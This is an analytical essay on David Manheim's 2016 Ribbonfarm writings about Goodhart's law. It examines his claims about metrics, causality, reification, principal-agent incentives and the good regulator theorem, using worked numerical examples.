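# David Manheim's "Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard"

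## The 2016 essay and its distinction between a measure and a metric

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number tends to become less informative once people use it to control something. A school that rewards teachers for test scores, for instance, may get higher scores without getting more learning. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. On 9 June 2016, David Manheim published an essay about it, *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, on the blog Ribbonfarm. Manheim tried to explain how the problem arises and argued that nobody who manages a complicated organisation can wholly escape it.

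Manheim came to the subject from risk analysis and public policy. According to his résumé on Impactio, he was a risk analyst at Risk Management Solutions from 2009 to 2012. He was then at the Pardee RAND Graduate School until December 2017, including when the essay came out. The Foresight Institute, which made him a fellow in 2021, says he has a doctorate in public policy and decision theory and has worked on infectious disease, flood insurance and terrorist finance. He later founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, and says on the funding site Manifund that he heads its research and policy work.

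Venkatesh Rao ran the blog Ribbonfarm from July 2007 to November 2024, publishing long essays on technology, organisations and decision-making under the tagline "constructions in magical thinking". He opened it to many other writers between 2013 and 2018, a period described in Ribbonfarm's *For New Readers* as its collaborative era. Manheim was a regular contributor, and Ribbonfarm's *Complete 2016 Roundup* (2016) lists four posts by him from that year. His essay is a blog post with jokes, a comic strip and links in place of references, and he sketches many of its steps without proving them.

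### How the essay came about

The essay grew out of an argument about companies. In March 2016 Manheim had published *Go Corporate or Go Home* (2016), in which he asked why start-ups turn into bureaucracies when they succeed. His answer turned on legibility, a word that Ribbonfarm's readers knew from one of Rao's best-known posts. An organisation is legible if the people running it can see who does what and what depends on whom. In a very small firm the founders carry all of this in their heads. That stops working quickly, because the number of possible patterns of connection explodes as people join. Manheim put it at 156 patterns for seven people and over a quarter of a million for ten. (Both figures are one step out. Six people allow 156 patterns and seven allow 1,044, so the true numbers are worse for the founders than he thought.)

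Large firms therefore settle on tree-shaped organisation charts, and on databases from which a manager can pull the profit per vendor or the revenue per employee. This makes them less flexible. Manheim's example was GitHub, a software company that was then replacing its flat structure with supervisors and middle managers. The founders of a small company can promote people as soon as they see good work, but once managers no longer know everybody, they need a metric to find good work at all.

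Under that post a reader, Deepak Franklin, asked about holacracy, a management scheme that divides a company into self-managing parts with defined roles. Manheim replied that he would have to read more. He answered in September in *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, a sequel to the June essay. There he credited Franklin with the idea of decoupling the parts of a corporation and said that it was much of what had led him to metrics, but judged it only a partial solution. Decoupling leads to metrics because independent units do not coordinate themselves. Somebody still has to define what each unit owes the others, choose a metric for each and attach incentives to it. If the metrics are not good enough for this, decoupling moves the coordination problem without solving it.

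Manheim was probably interested in the law before this exchange. In the same sequel, he thanked the researcher Abram Demski for starting him on this line of thought. Demski had pointed him to a paper on regulating systems "a couple years ago".

### Four wordings of one law

People quote Goodhart's law in several forms, which make different claims. Goodhart's own version is about statistics: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." A regularity here is a relation between quantities that has held so far. For example, a central bank may notice that two economic quantities move together, try to steer one by changing the other, and find that they no longer move together. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this sentence as the original formulation before sorting such failures into kinds.

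The social scientist Donald T. Campbell held that the more governments and institutions rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Campbell's version, as use of the indicator grows, it becomes less reliable and the activity it measures gets worse. In the September sequel, Manheim wrote that Campbell probably deserves more of the credit for the law as people now cite it.

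The shorter, popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, traces it to page 308 of a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities. Manheim's later paper *Building Less Flawed Metrics* lists that article in its references. So the best-known statement of the law is neither by Goodhart nor about monetary policy. The wording also changes as people copy it. For example, the page for the 2019 episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking in which Manheim explains the law has "ceases to become" instead of "ceases to be."

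Manheim's essay gives another version, which he introduces as the typical paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a metric, it ceases to be a good measure." The usual word is "target", which means something narrower. A target is a value that somebody is supposed to reach. A metric, as Manheim uses the word, is any measure on which somebody bases a decision, whether or not anyone has named a value to aim at. His sentence is therefore broader than Strathern's. It is also further from Goodhart's, since it drops the statistical relation and the cautious "tend to". It leaves out Campbell's point that the underlying activity suffers too, although much of the essay is about that.

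Taken literally, the broad version is too strong. A doctor can use a thermometer reading to choose a treatment without making the thermometer a worse measure, because a fever does not change in response to the doctor's policy on fevers. Manheim admitted in September that he had "cheated" with the paraphrase. The June essay needs a narrower claim, about numbers that describe people and organisations that can react to how the numbers are used.

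### Measure, metric and goal

Manheim's usage in the essay implies three definitions, though he doesn't list them. A measure is a number that describes some feature of a system. A metric is a measure that somebody uses to make decisions or set incentives. The goal is what that person wants, and the metric is a stand-in for it.

Manheim's recurring example is test scores. A school might set a mathematics test each spring and use the results to predict which pupils will struggle the following year. The score is then a measure, and it is useful if pupils who have learned more tend to score higher, even if it is an imperfect record of learning. Manheim writes that the score is only a measure "until you use it to determine graduation requirements". If the school requires a certain score to graduate, the score becomes a metric, even if the test and marking stay the same. Pupils and teachers then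 have a reason to raise the score whether or not it reflects more learning, which was the school's goal.

A measure differs from a metric in how it is used, so one number can be both at once for different users. The distinction is not always clear. If the school gives extra lessons to the pupils with the worst predictions, it has already used the score to make a decision, although few pupils will change their behaviour because of it. Manheim does not say how much has to depend on a number before problems arise. Campbell's "the more ... the more" handles such cases better than two separate categories because it treats the problem as a matter of degree.

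Manheim gives two further, linked examples from finance. Investors care about bond ratings because the ratings measure the risk of default, until somebody uses them to determine how much capital a bank must hold in reserve. Regulators care about those reserves because they measure whether the bank is solvent, until the regulators write reserve requirements. Since the ratings determine the required reserves, and the reserves are used to judge solvency, an error in the ratings can distort the judgement of solvency.

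Manheim does not use his terms strictly. In places he calls any summary number a metric, and he opens with a story about measurement in general. His three-year-old son wanted to know whether a piece of paper would fit in an envelope. Manheim tried to show him how to measure the width of each and compare the two, but the boy did not follow, so Manheim eventually let him push the paper at the envelope and see that it would not go in. He concluded that comparing things indirectly, using a number, is a learned skill that adults do not use instinctively either. This kind of measurement is about as safe as any, because an envelope's width does not change in response to being measured.

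### Three reasons to measure, and what each one costs

Manheim writes about how metrics fail, but he thinks rather well of them. He says that wherever they have spread, "overall, the world seems to have improved", and he repeats near the end that they make things better overall, to the extent that they encourage a system's true goals. His only evidence is the general course of history. Measurement spread alongside modern medicine, industry and much else, so the correlation cannot show how much of the improvement measurement caused. Manheim expects people to keep using metrics despite the problems he describes, and he thinks large organisations cannot do without them.

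Manheim suggests that measurement is worth having when intuition may be wrong, when one cannot simply trust people, or when a system is too complex to grasp. A number can help with each problem, but each time it brings a weakness of its own.

Manheim begins his discussion of intuition with a saying usually credited to the management writer Peter Drucker, "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it." He thinks it is half right at best. Liz Ryan had objected in *Forbes* that managers handle unmeasurable things all the time and do fine. Psychologists have found evidence for both views. Daniel Kahneman found that human judgement has systematic biases, and that people can improve their decisions by moving past their first impressions. Gary Klein found that firefighters make excellent decisions without metrics. In what Klein called recognition-primed decision making, an experienced person recognises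 the kind of situation and acts on that recognition without weighing up options. Kahneman and Klein have since agreed that raw intuition beats reflection in some domains.

Manheim advises against relying on intuition to decide which domain one is in. He turns to Douglas Hubbard, the author of *How to Measure Anything*, who counts any observation as a measurement if it "tells you more than you knew before", however fuzzy it is. Hubbard reports that the biggest gains typically come in areas where nobody has measured anything yet. Manheim finds this persuasive but has a reservation about cost. Hubbard's method uses the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from knowing something before making it. A measurement is worthwhile only if that improvement exceeds its cost, and working this out properly is itself laborious. People who adopt Hubbard's slogan but skip the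 calculation can easily spend more on a number than it adds to an educated guess. The number may also replace good judgement instead of serving as a check on it. Manheim says he has "no simple answers" about where to draw the line.

Trust is the more practical matter. If a first-year student claims to be the smartest person in the class, a stranger can check the student's score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, to see whether the claim is plausible. A manager has a gut feeling that Sally is the worst of the team leaders, but her division does well and few of her staff leave. In both cases people can use the number instead of knowing the person. John, a job applicant, has an impressive sales record, but he supplied all the statistics that support it. An employer who relies on them is trusting John's data and how he prepared them instead of his character.

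Verification is the obvious remedy. Manheim's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has drug companies run the clinical trials of their own products under the motto "trust, but verify". Where checking is hard, though, organisations tend to settle for what is easy to verify rather than what would be useful to know. Testing companies do better by splitting up the work so that nobody has both the motive and the opportunity to cheat. Supervisors watch the candidates, the graders are anonymous, and the people who write the questions gain nothing from anybody's result. Manheim thinks this works, but it is expensive and not always worth the cost, and it replaces a problem of trust with a more complicated organisation.

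Holly Balcom, one of the first readers to comment, described what happens without such a separation. Balcom was setting up a pay-for-performance scheme for a large group of doctors, who had designed the scoring system themselves. They immediately began to game it for what Balcom called "a surprisingly small amount" of money, and none of them trusted the data. This is one person's anecdote, but it fits Manheim's point closely.

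Manheim's SAT example is slightly at odds with his argument. Colleges have long based admissions on the score, which makes it a metric in his terms, so by his paraphrase of Goodhart it should no longer be a good measure. Yet he sensibly recommends it as a check on a boast. The most likely reason it still works is the one he gives, that testing companies spend a great deal on keeping the score reliable. Evidently, a measure can remain good despite some use as a metric if someone pays to protect it from manipulation.

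The essay becomes more pessimistic when it turns to complexity. Manheim argues that an organisation could once be only as complicated as people could understand, and that measurement removed this limit. A manager who can read revenue by division does not have to know the divisions, so the firm can grow too large to run on even flawed intuition or personal trust. It then cannot give up the numbers, because nobody could run it without them. Manheim's March post describes the same growing company, but here he focuses on its reporting system.

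People in charge who rely on a metric see only a summary of the system. Manheim compares them to someone who reads the blurb instead of the book, and remarks that a system worth summarising with a metric is also worth understanding. Unlike a blurb, a metric can change what it summarises. When it determines pay, promotion or funding, it changes what people in the organisation do, and so changes the organisation while managers are still using the metric to run it. Manheim identifies this change with Goodhart's law, and attributes it to what a single number leaves out, neglect of what causes what, and the habit of mistaking the number for the thing it measures.

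## Three reasons a metric departs from its goal

Manheim treats the three causes as steps in one argument. In the Ribbonfarm essay, he says that a metric with reduced dimensions will "always" ignore causality, and that once people mistake such a metric for the goal, it will "inevitably" give them the wrong incentives. Both claims would be easier to defend without those adverbs.

### What one number leaves out

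Manheim starts with economics, where he can count how much information is lost. If n people share g kinds of goods, it takes (n − 1) × g numbers to describe who has what. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol share six loaves and six bottles of milk. Ann gets three loaves and one bottle, and Ben gets two of each. These four numbers fix the whole distribution, because Carol must get the remaining loaf and three bottles. Three more numbers record how much each person values the result. To find the best distribution, an economist combines these three into a single number, "social utility", and looks for the distribution that maximizes it.

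Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol each rate their share at 7 out of 10, for a total of 21. Another distribution might fully satisfy Ann and Ben but give Carol almost nothing she wants, for ratings of 10, 10 and 1. The total is still 21, so a planner who looks only at totals has no reason to prefer either distribution. The planner could instead compare the lowest ratings, 7 and 1, but would then miss any improvement for Ann or Ben that did nothing for Carol.

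Losing dimensions does no harm in itself. A thermometer reduces the motion of many molecules to one number, and few people need the rest of the information. Manheim agrees that the loss matters only when somebody acts on the simplified number. Even then, it matters only if the missing information would have changed the decision. A planner who refused to calculate any total would still have to weigh Carol's interests against Ann's in order to choose. So the loss of dimensions makes it possible for a metric to diverge from its goal, but something else has to cause the divergence.

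Manheim draws a stronger conclusion, at least for economics. In a passage full of jokes about economists, he says that Arrow's theorem and its extensions make a correct metric impossible and that "there's no way to distribute things fairly". Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, is narrower. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow asked whether any procedure can turn individual rankings of some options into one ranking for the group. The procedure must accept any combination of rankings and always return a consistent one. It must also follow a unanimous preference, let nobody dictate the result, and compare any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Arrow proved that with more than two options, no procedure meets all of these conditions.

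The trouble is easy to see with majority voting. Let Ann, Ben and Carol divide just the six loaves, each wanting as many as possible, and give them three options:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ben and Carol prefer Y to X, Ann and Carol prefer Z to Y, and Ann and Ben prefer X to Z. These majority preferences form a cycle, so voting gives no ranking of the three options. Yet two loaves each is obviously a fair distribution, so the failure to rank every option does not imply that none of them is fair.

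With several goods and different tastes, an equal split may be wasteful, but economists have an answer for many such cases too. They call a distribution envy-free if nobody would rather have somebody else's share. If Ann, Ben and Carol have equal budgets and buy bread and milk in a competitive market, nobody will envy anybody, since each could have bought what the others bought. Under standard conditions the result is also efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* reports many such positive results and contrasts them with Arrow's. But they don't cover every case. For example, when people with unequal skills must produce the goods themselves, there may be no distribution that is both efficient and envy-free.

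Manheim's mention of extensions to Arrow's theorem is fair, though those extensions still concern the ranking of options. The theorem assumes that people might have any preferences at all, which fits badly with dividing goods among people who simply want more. But Adler, of Duke University, points out in a book review that economists have extended the theorem to economic settings.

The theorem also fits poorly with the metric Manheim is criticising. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, which is how the total of 21 is calculated. If the ratings are comparable between people, the planner has information that Arrow excluded, and his theorem does not rule out the total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using such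 comparable measurements, and may even need them. If the ratings are not comparable, the total is meaningless, and rejecting it doesn't require Arrow's proof. Manheim's broader case survives this, because for most other systems he claims no impossibility result and relies only on the loss of dimensions.

### Grades and their causes

A number that is useful for prediction may be useless for control. Manheim explains why with a diagram that Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, drew for a course at Carnegie Mellon University. In the lecture notes, *Causal Modeling, Especially Graphical Causal Models* (2011), it first appears as an abstract puzzle with seven variables, and Shalizi then suggests reading them as facts about a student who takes two statistics courses, 401 and then 402. Arrows run from causes to effects:

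- What the student learned in 401 affects the quality of the work in 401, and also the grade in 402.
- Enjoyment of statistics affects the quality of the work in 401 and the effort the student puts into 402.
- The quality of the work in 401 determines the grade in 401.
- This semester's workload affects the effort put into 402, which in turn affects the grade in 402.

The grade in 401 has no arrow leading out of it, so it causes nothing. It predicts the grade in 402 because learning and enjoyment affect both grades. Shalizi's own example compares two students who put equal effort into 402, one of whom has a much heavier workload. That student probably enjoys statistics more, and so probably did better in 401. This semester's workload therefore helps to "retrodict" last semester's grade, even though taking on more work now can't improve that grade.

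Manheim defines a cause as something that changes its effect when we "magically manipulate" it and leave everything else alone. Shalizi's notes turn this into a procedure for working out what happens if somebody sets a variable to a certain value. We delete the arrows that lead into the variable in the causal graph, fix its value, and work out the consequences along the remaining arrows. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is its distribution when somebody makes X equal x.

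An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Leaving workload aside, suppose the 401 grade is the average of a student's learning and enjoyment, both out of 100. Suppose also that effort in 402 equals enjoyment of 401, and that the 402 grade is the average of learning in 401 and effort in 402. A student with 60 for learning and 70 for enjoyment gets 65 in both courses. Every student gets the same grade in both, so the 401 grade predicts the 402 grade perfectly. The department then tries to improve results in 402 by raising grades in 401.

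| What the department does | Learning in 401 | Grade in 401 | Grade in 402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Adds ten marks to every 401 grade | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| Teaches 401 better | 80 | 75 | 75 |

The 401 grades alone don't distinguish the second policy from the third. Both produce a 75, but only better teaching helps the student in 402. The department could also inflate the 402 grades, as Manheim notes, but the student would still have learned nothing more. Adding ten marks to everybody preserves the order of the students, so the 401 grade would still show who is likely to do well. If some teachers added ten marks and others none, the grade would also become a worse predictor.

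In real cases, raising the number often does some good, but less than the correlation suggests. Shalizi (2016), in *Graphical Causal Models*, uses the example of brushing one's teeth. Brushing may protect the heart by preventing gum disease and the inflammation that comes with it, but people who brush regularly also tend to exercise and eat well. A health service that compared brushers with non-brushers would attribute some of the benefits of exercise and diet to brushing, and a campaign for brushing would help less than it expected.

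The claim that a metric with reduced dimensions always ignores causality is too strong, because a single number can measure a causal effect. The method that shows that intervening on the 401 grade is useless can also produce such a number. In the invented course, setting learning to 80 instead of 60 raises the 402 grade by 10 marks, and Shalizi's notes describe how to compute average effects in this way. The drug trials that Manheim mentions elsewhere in the essay are another counterexample. If researchers give a drug to a random half of the patients and a placebo to the rest, the difference in recovery rates is a single number that estimates the drug's effect.

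Elsewhere, Manheim says more carefully that simple metrics cannot represent the causal structure. This is also true of the 10 marks, since nobody could reconstruct the diagram from the figure that was worked out from it. A teacher who receives only a target number therefore doesn't learn which ways of reaching it would also serve the goal. This limitation is enough to support the rest of his argument.

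### Mistaking the number for the thing

Manheim's third cause is reification, which means treating an abstraction as though it were a real part of the system. He introduces it with optical illusions, such as the one where people look at a few black shapes with gaps in them and see a white triangle that nobody drew. He thinks people do something similar with numbers. They speak of someone's IQ, for instance, as a property of the person, like height, when it is a test result.

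Average IQ scores rose substantially over a long period, a trend called the Flynn effect. Manheim praises Wikipedia's article on it for saying that test scores rose, not that intelligence did. The scores might have risen partly because people became more familiar with such tests. People will consider that possibility only if they distinguish the score from the ability. Manheim calls confusing the two relatively harmless here because nobody is yet using the measure to make decisions. But schools and courts have long used IQ scores, for example to judge whether somebody has an intellectual disability, so by his definition IQ is often a metric.

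Manheim also suggests, in passing, a way to tell a measure from what people care about. *Forbes* magazine, for example, had recently realised that its way of estimating wealth was perhaps badly calibrated. Manheim says that when a metric stops working, people stop caring about the metric but still care about what it measures, and reification is the failure to do this.

Manheim's chain from bond ratings to reserves to solvency has two places where a metric can depart from its goal. Suppose that a regulator requires a bank to hold £2 million in capital against £100 million of top-rated bonds, and £8 million if the rating is poor. The bank buys top-rated bonds and holds £2 million, and the bonds then lose £5 million. The bank is insolvent even though it followed the rules. The regulator treated the rating as if it were the risk, and the required capital as if it were safety. The rule also gave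 the bank a reason to look for bonds with better ratings than they deserved, since these need the same small reserve as safe bonds and usually pay more. That search would make ratings a worse guide to risk among the bonds that banks hold, even if the agencies rated every bond as carefully as before.

### Bonuses and teaching to the test

Manheim connects these reasons through economists' principal-agent problem, in which a principal sets a task, an agent carries it out, and the two may want different things. He credits the economist Stephen Ross with first formalising a solution, which typically combines a base payment with a bonus for success. But the bonus has to depend on some measure of success.

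In Manheim's example, a school wants its pupils to get better at mathematics and reading. It measures this with tests, but the scores also depend on many other things, including pupils' backgrounds and test-taking skills. The school tells teachers to improve learning but judges them by the scores, so in practice it tells them to raise scores. Teachers can do that by teaching mathematics, or by teaching pupils to try each multiple-choice answer in the equation until one works. If the question is 3x + 5 = 20 and the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6, a pupil can find the answer in at most four attempts without knowing how to solve an equation.

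The harm depends on how much each teaching method raises scores and learning. Suppose a teacher has ten hours, and that an hour of algebra adds one point to the average score and one unit of learning, while an hour of test technique adds two points and no learning. Spending all ten hours on algebra adds ten points and ten units of learning, while spending them on technique adds twenty points and no learning. If the school pays by the point, teaching technique earns the teacher twice the bonus. With a different test that rewarded an hour of algebra more than an hour of technique, the same bonus would encourage the teaching the school wanted.

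The teacher may fully understand the difference between scores and learning and still pursue the bonus. Manheim gives reification, or confusing a metric with its goal, a larger role than this example suggests. After observing that somebody can raise a metric without affecting what it measures, he writes, "This fact wouldn't be a problem if we kept it in mind constantly".

His own readers supplied evidence against that. The doctors in Holly Balcom's pay scheme gamed a scoring system that they had designed and did not trust, so they were hardly mistaking the score for reality. The principal need not be confused either. Simon Whyte, a paediatric anaesthetist who commented that September, was preparing a talk on which measures of care quality to use, and said none was perfect. A hospital can know its measures are imperfect and still have nothing better to use.

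An animal can exploit a reward without understanding its purpose. Trainers at a marine institute in Mississippi gave dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought from the pool. One dolphin, Kelly, reportedly kept paper under a rock and tore off a small piece whenever a trainer passed. The conflict between the trainers' goal of a clean pool and Kelly's goal of getting fish is enough to explain this behavior.

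The difference matters for what to do about a failing metric. If a school has forgotten that scores are not learning, somebody can remind it, and it may look at pupils' work again or change the test. Reminding the teacher in the example above would achieve nothing, because the bonus would still favour test technique. The school would have to change the payment or watch what happens in lessons. (The 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant puts failures that involve agents with goals of their own in a separate class.)

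Reification probably does the most harm when the principal is the one doing it. A school that mistakes rising scores for rising learning has no reason to check, so the gap between them can grow for years. But Manheim did not need reification to explain why the gap opens. Replying to a comment on the day the essay came out, he said that the gap between an imperfect metric and its goal "will widen as the system finds ways to optimize for the metric". That explanation requires an incomplete metric and people with a reason to raise it, and it holds whether or not they confuse the metric with the goal.

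### Engagement and recidivism

Near the end of the essay, Manheim applies the argument to two algorithms, one of them Facebook's. When Facebook set its software to select for user engagement, the software began to select for what Manheim calls "sensationalism and garbage". He took the example from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had concluded that algorithms are not neutral. Manheim argued instead that an algorithm is neutral until somebody uses it to pursue a goal through a metric, which then biases the whole system. Both thought the system Facebook was running was biased, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks.

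Measuring engagement loses dimensions because a click does not show whether a reader found an article useful or was angry about it. It is less clear whose goal the metric missed. Engagement was a poor proxy if Facebook wanted well-informed users, but it may have been a good one if the company wanted people to stay on the site and see advertisements. In that case, the users had a different goal from the company. Manheim writes of "the true goals of the system" as though a system had only one set, which makes a conflict of interest between Facebook and its users look like a measurement error.

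His other example is predicting recidivism, which is when a convicted person reoffends. He says that a metric for reducing it creates racial bias, because it collapses several goals into one number that leaves out fairness, "so the system doesn't make itself fair". The subject was in the news after ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in May 2016 on COMPAS, a risk score that courts in Florida used. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. The company that made the score replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

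Manheim's diagnosis suggests fixing the problem by including fairness in the metric. Later that year Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that, except in special cases, no score can meet both ProPublica's definition of fairness and the company's.

Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 people in group B will. A court uses a score to label some people high risk. In both groups, the court labels 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it labels reoffend.

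| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 10 | 4 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk. The arithmetic produces this gap whatever the designers of the score intended. The court could equalise the rate of wrong labels by using a stricter threshold for group A, but it would then miss more of that group's reoffenders, and a high-risk label would mean something different in each group. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

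These results partly support Manheim, because fairness has several dimensions and a single score cannot preserve them all. But the results also count against his explanation of the bias. A designer who had thought about fairness from the start would have met the same conflict, and the court would still have to decide which kind of equality to give up.

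## Whether every metric must fail, and what Manheim revised

Near the end of the June essay on Ribbonfarm, Manheim writes that "it is impossible to get metrics exactly right", and that the pressure of the system will therefore always make metric and goal diverge. A reader, Bill Gienke, described the process as a circle in which a new goal leads to new measurements, then to a new metric and new decisions, which change the goal again. Manheim agreed, but replied that the gap between metric and goal would still widen. He wrote that "no amount of analysis" would change this, because no metric can fully represent a complex system.

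This could mean any of three things:

- No metric matches its goal exactly.
- The gap grows as people try harder to raise the metric.
- The goal ends up worse served than if nobody had used the metric.

Take again the teacher who can spend an hour on algebra, for one point and one unit of learning, or on test technique, for two points and no learning. Suppose she cares about her pupils but would also like a bonus, and responds to its size like this:

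| Bonus | Hours of algebra | Hours of technique | Points gained | Learning gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Small | 8 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Large | 3 | 7 | 17 | 3 |

The small bonus creates a gap of four between points and learning, but the pupils still learn more than before because she works longer. With the large bonus, the gap is fourteen, and the pupils learn half as much as they did with no bonus.

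Manheim gives good reasons to think that no metric is exact when the goal is as complicated as education. The gap between metric and goal grows only if people have a way to raise the metric that does less for the goal, and find it worth their while. A typing test is an imperfect guide to how fast somebody types at work, since some candidates are nervous. But if the text is new each time, candidates can hardly improve their scores except by learning to type faster, so pressure needn't widen the gap. Manheim doesn't show that metrics leave goals worse served, and he doesn't believe it as a general rule, since he thinks metrics make things better overall.

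### The September essay

Manheim published the sequel, *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, on Ribbonfarm on 29 September 2016. After admitting that he had "cheated" with his paraphrase, he called Goodhart's original sentence "false, at least sometimes". He offered no counterexample, but argued that regularities collapse for particular reasons and so can survive where those reasons are absent. This objection is a little unfair to Goodhart, who wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse. It applies more strongly to Manheim's own wording in June, which said "always".

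He also lowered the standard for metrics. In the June essay he had implied that only a perfect model captures a system well enough, which he now called "partly true". He warned against the Nirvana fallacy, which is rejecting a workable option because it falls short of an ideal that doesn't exist. People who run organisations have to manage with imperfect models. To explain what goes wrong when they do, he used a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

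### What the good regulator theorem proves

Manheim asked readers to suppose that the problems he had described in June did not exist. If nobody had to be trusted, nothing was simplified and everything was represented correctly, he argued, metrics would work. He said Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had proved this. By his account, optimal regulation requires a regulator that can predict the system perfectly and therefore contains a model "isomorphic" to it, meaning one that matches it part for part.

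Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, proved something narrower. In their model, a system is in one of several states S, each with a fixed probability. The regulator takes an action R, which may depend on the state, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is best when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

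If a regulator's actions in some state led to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by favouring whichever of those outcomes is already more common overall, so it would not be optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. It then follows a rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby count a regulator that follows such a rule as a model of the system.

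A heating system that warms a house on cold days, cools it on hot days and does nothing on mild ones keeps it at 20 degrees by following a fixed rule from weather to action. A system that tosses a coin on cold days to choose between two equally good heaters does just as well without such a rule. Conant and Ashby allow for such regulators but call them unnecessarily complex. The rule may also ignore many differences in the weather. If frost and wind call for the same amount of heating, the regulator can respond to both in the same way. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the best rule is to do nothing, which is hardly a model of the weather. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. He argued that the claim is false if modelling means reconstructing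 a system's variables and structure.

So the theorem does not show that a regulator has to predict everything, and it has little to do with Goodhart's law. Low entropy does not guarantee a good outcome. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood mentions a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F and still counts as "good". The example comes from Daniel Scholten, whose paper on the theorem Manheim had recommended to his readers. Also, the probabilities of the states are constant in the proof, though Conant and Ashby say they may drift slowly. In Manheim's cases they change because people react to the regulator.

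He was also wrong to say that control theorists know the theorem as the internal model principle. That is a different result, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the mid-1970s. Roughly, a feedback controller must contain a model of how a disturbance behaves over time if it is to cancel the disturbance completely, even when engineers know the machine's properties only approximately. For example, a car with cruise control slows down when it reaches a long, even slope. A controller that keeps adding throttle for as long as the car is too slow will eventually restore the exact speed, without using figures for the car's weight or the hill's steepness. It keeps a running total of past errors, which acts as a model of a constant disturbance because it can maintain a constant force against the hill's pull.

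The distinction matters because Manheim states as a rule that nobody can control a system without being able to predict it, but feedback often makes prediction unnecessary. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Harwood's explanation, pointed out that a thermostat responds to the room's temperature without sensing the weather. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, likewise note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. Feedback does require observing the error, though, and a school can't measure how much its pupils have learned as directly as a thermostat measures temperature.

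### Metrics and the behaviour people choose

Manheim's next step doesn't need the theorem. Whoever runs a complex system controls only part of it, using a simplified model that is useful because it captures some real regularities. But other people control other parts, and if they understand the model, they can exploit what it leaves out. Employees study the pay scheme to maximize their bonuses. Drug companies learn what the Food and Drug Administration requires and look for the cheapest way to get approval, and manufacturers do the same with pollution rules and fines.

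He also puts this in statistical terms. A metric can be an unbiased estimate of the goal across all the possible ways of behaving, meaning that its errors average out to zero, and still be biased for the behaviour that people choose once it matters to them. Suppose a manager at a call centre estimates how many problems each worker solves in a day from the number of calls they close:

| How the worker spends the day | Problems solved | Manager's estimate |
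|---|---|---|
| Takes long breaks | 4 | 3 |
| Follows the script | 10 | 9 |
| Stays on the line until the problem is solved | 14 | 10 |
| Hangs up on difficult callers | 8 | 14 |

If a quarter of the staff work in each way, they solve nine problems each on average, and the average estimate is also nine. When the manager starts paying by the estimate, everybody hangs up on difficult callers. The average estimate rises to 14, while the average number of problems solved falls to eight. None of the workers wanted to leave problems unsolved. As Manheim says, agents don't necessarily oppose the larger goal and are just pursuing their own.

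The manager could correct the formula for workers who want money, but it might still fail for those who want a quiet day. Manheim is right that a metric that works for one set of motives may not work for another. But it doesn't follow that distortion is "inevitable", as he says, because all metrics are simplifications and all people have goals of their own. If workers who hung up on difficult callers had closed fewer calls than those who stayed on the line, the same people with the same motives would have had no reason to hang up.

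### Unclear goals and the case for a mission

The sequel's title refers to a different problem, which is that people follow a clear metric instead of a vague goal. Manheim calls a goal underspecified if its holder has only a rough idea of it, and he thinks most people's goals are like this. He calls metrics overpowered because they are precise and easy to use by comparison.

His example is his own use of Twitter, where he had no definite purpose and found himself drawn towards followers, retweets and "engagements". When he posted links to his work, engagement was much higher if he included a screenshot of an interesting passage. He thought this was a great idea until he saw from the detailed figures that people were clicking on the image to read it instead of following the link, so he was gaining engagement but losing readers. Nobody was gaming a rule, as he was both principal and agent.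 Because more data helped him find the mistake, the example also suggests that a second metric can sometimes correct the first.

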